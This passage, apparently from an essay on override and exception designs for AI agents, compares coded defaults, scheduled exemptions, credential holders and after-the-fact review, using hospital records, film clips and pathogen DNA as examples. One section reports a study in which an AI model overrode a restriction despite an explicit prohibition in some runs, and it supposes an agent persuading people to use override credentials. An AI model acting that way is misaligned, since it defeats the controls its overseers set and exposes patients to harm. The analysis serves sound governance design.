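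For scheduled exemptions, a hospital committee could review the rules each month and give every exemption an end date. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) includes such exemptions, which are approved beforehand, limited in time and logged. If the hospital also had a break-glass path, the committee would have better evidence than the Copyright Office usually gets, because it could see what staff had done. Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues suggest in *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare using Policy Spaces* that supervisors study the log of unplanned overrides, then turn the common, proper ones into written permissions and the abusive ones into bans that no emergency can override. Proofs that took less work would let the hospital verify its rules again after each change. But monthly reviews can't handle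 an unforeseen request that needs an answer before the next meeting.

An independent holder could sign a credential that night. The escrow agent that Burk and Cohen proposed would have released keys without asking why. A holder of medical credentials should at least check that the request comes from a real hospital, because disclosing a patient's file can't be undone. *Patient-centric health data sovereignty* (2023) gives this role to a government body. The system sets up the body's access to each record when someone uploads it, so the body can respond immediately. But the body can open every file, and so could anyone who broke into its systems.

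In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for AI agents in general, certified human operators sign emergency overrides with credentials the agent can't access. The design's main proof covers only what the agent does on its own authority, so it stays valid when an override is used but doesn't protect a patient whose records leave that way. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) handles this better by sending overrides through the system's ordinary checks, with a narrower scope, short-lived certificates and a compulsory review afterwards.

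Under the fourth design, the agent would send the notes as soon as the other hospital gave a name and a reason, much as a German platform has to publish a flagged video. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that control robots, treats this as one of several settings. Operators can require approval for every act, require it only for risky acts, or just inspect the record later. Povey's version relied on being able to repair damage, such as by restoring a wrongly changed file. A hospital can't undo a disclosure, so later review can only discourage the next one and lead to compensation for the patient.

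The table shows how far a proof could go for each design.

| Design | What a verifier can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Coded default | The agent sends only the listed facts, only to registered hospitals, and stays within its limit | That the other hospital needed them, or needed nothing more |
| Scheduled exemption | The exemption covers only the stated cases and stops on its end date | That the committee chose the right cases |
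| Independent holder | Every override has a valid, unexpired credential and a log entry, and a valid credential always works | That the holder was right to sign, or will answer the phone |
| Presumption with later review | Every request with a name and a reason goes through, and the log records it first | That the reason is true, or that anyone reads the log |

### Weighing the two mistakes

The choice between allowing and refusing depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a request is abusive, *H* the harm if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a proper one. Allowing a request costs *p*·*H* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)·*B*. The hospital should therefore allow a request and review it later when:

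*p*·*H* < (1 − *p*)·*B*

This is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*), which gives the highest rate of abuse worth tolerating. *H* should include only the harm that review can't put right. That harm is often small for copying because a court can award damages.

The figures below are invented, but the results would still hold after large changes to most of them. The benefit of sending the notes is based on an assumed increase of one percentage point in the patient's chance of survival and a value of $5 million per life.

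| Request | *p* | *H* | *B* | *p*·*H* | (1 − *p*)·*B* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clip from an old film | 20% | $50 | $100 | $10 | $80 | Allow |
| One patient's notes | 10% | $20,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $45,000 | Allow |
| All 100,000 patients' records | 10% | $2 billion | $50,000 | $200 million | $45,000 | Refuse |
| DNA for a dangerous pathogen | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $1 million | $100 million | About $1 million | Refuse |

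Releasing the film clip is worthwhile unless more than two-thirds of such requests are abusive. This supports giving out keys on request for most copying, but not for every film. If a leak before the premiere would cost a studio $10 million, releasing the clip is worthwhile only if no more than about 1 in 100,000 requests are abusive.

For the pathogen, the tolerable rate of abuse is one in a million requests. A laboratory would need to see about 3 million requests with no abuse among them to be 95% confident that the true rate was that low. It will never have that evidence, and if it allowed the requests and was wrong, it would find out only after someone had the pathogen. A hard block is therefore the better choice, even though nearly all the requests it stops may be legitimate.

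The two hospital rows have the same *p* and *B*, but the request for every patient's records could do 100,000 times as much harm, so the credential in the formula covers only one patient.

The inequality compares only an agent that releases everything with one that releases nothing. Suppose instead that an independent holder on duty rings the other hospital on its published number, and that this exposes nine in ten false requests. The expected harm from one patient's notes falls from $2,000 to $200. The call is better than releasing the notes unchecked if the delay costs less than $1,800 on average, which is likely for a planned operation but less certain for a patient who is bleeding. With these figures, the call is often better than both of the other options.

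### Will someone exploit the exception?

Many security engineers would object that *p* doesn't stay at 10%. Once people learn that a hospital releases records in an emergency, those who want records will invent emergencies. They can also steal a credential or deceive the person who signs it, and the proof covers neither. As overrides become routine, improper ones become harder to notice.

The agent may also look for a way around the rule. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports tests in which an explicit prohibition stopped two of three AI models from overriding a restriction, but the third still did so in 13 of 100 runs. An agent that can't reach the credentials could still try to persuade someone to use them.

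These are good reasons to expect some abuse of any exception path, but removing the path doesn't remove the need for it, and people tend to find another way around the rule. Ferreira and colleagues note that health workers frequently get round security rules to do their jobs. If the agent refuses to send the operation notes, a doctor may photograph the screen and send the picture from a personal phone. The hospital then can't log or control what the doctor sends. Film lecturers similarly used unlocking programs to get around DRM.

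Small penalties can also keep abuse down if they come quickly. In *Real-World Access Control*, Schneier describes research by a colleague, Johnson, on systems that let employees easily give themselves more access, then audit how they use it. Intel, for example, sent "speeding tickets" to employees who broke the rules. Schneier thinks a good system has to tolerate some good-faith violations. The email trial suggests that even a warning can prevent most repeat offences if it arrives the same day.

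This evidence is about employees, whom a hospital can identify and dismiss. It applies fairly well to an AI agent inside an organisation if the penalty falls on the person who made or approved the request, since an agent has no job to lose. It is a poor guide to the behaviour of members of the public with throwaway accounts, or of criminals who need to succeed only once.

None of these measures helps when a single success would be catastrophic. A warning can only prevent a second offence, and a credential limited to one pathogen still lets someone release that pathogen. Ardagna and colleagues put acts like this in a category that the system refuses even in an emergency. A laboratory with a good reason to make a banned sequence would have to ask for a change to the specification, and the designers would have to prove the new version before the machine could run it. This process is slow, like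 the Copyright Office's process for granting exemptions, but for a pathogen the delay is useful because it gives people time to find out who is asking and why.
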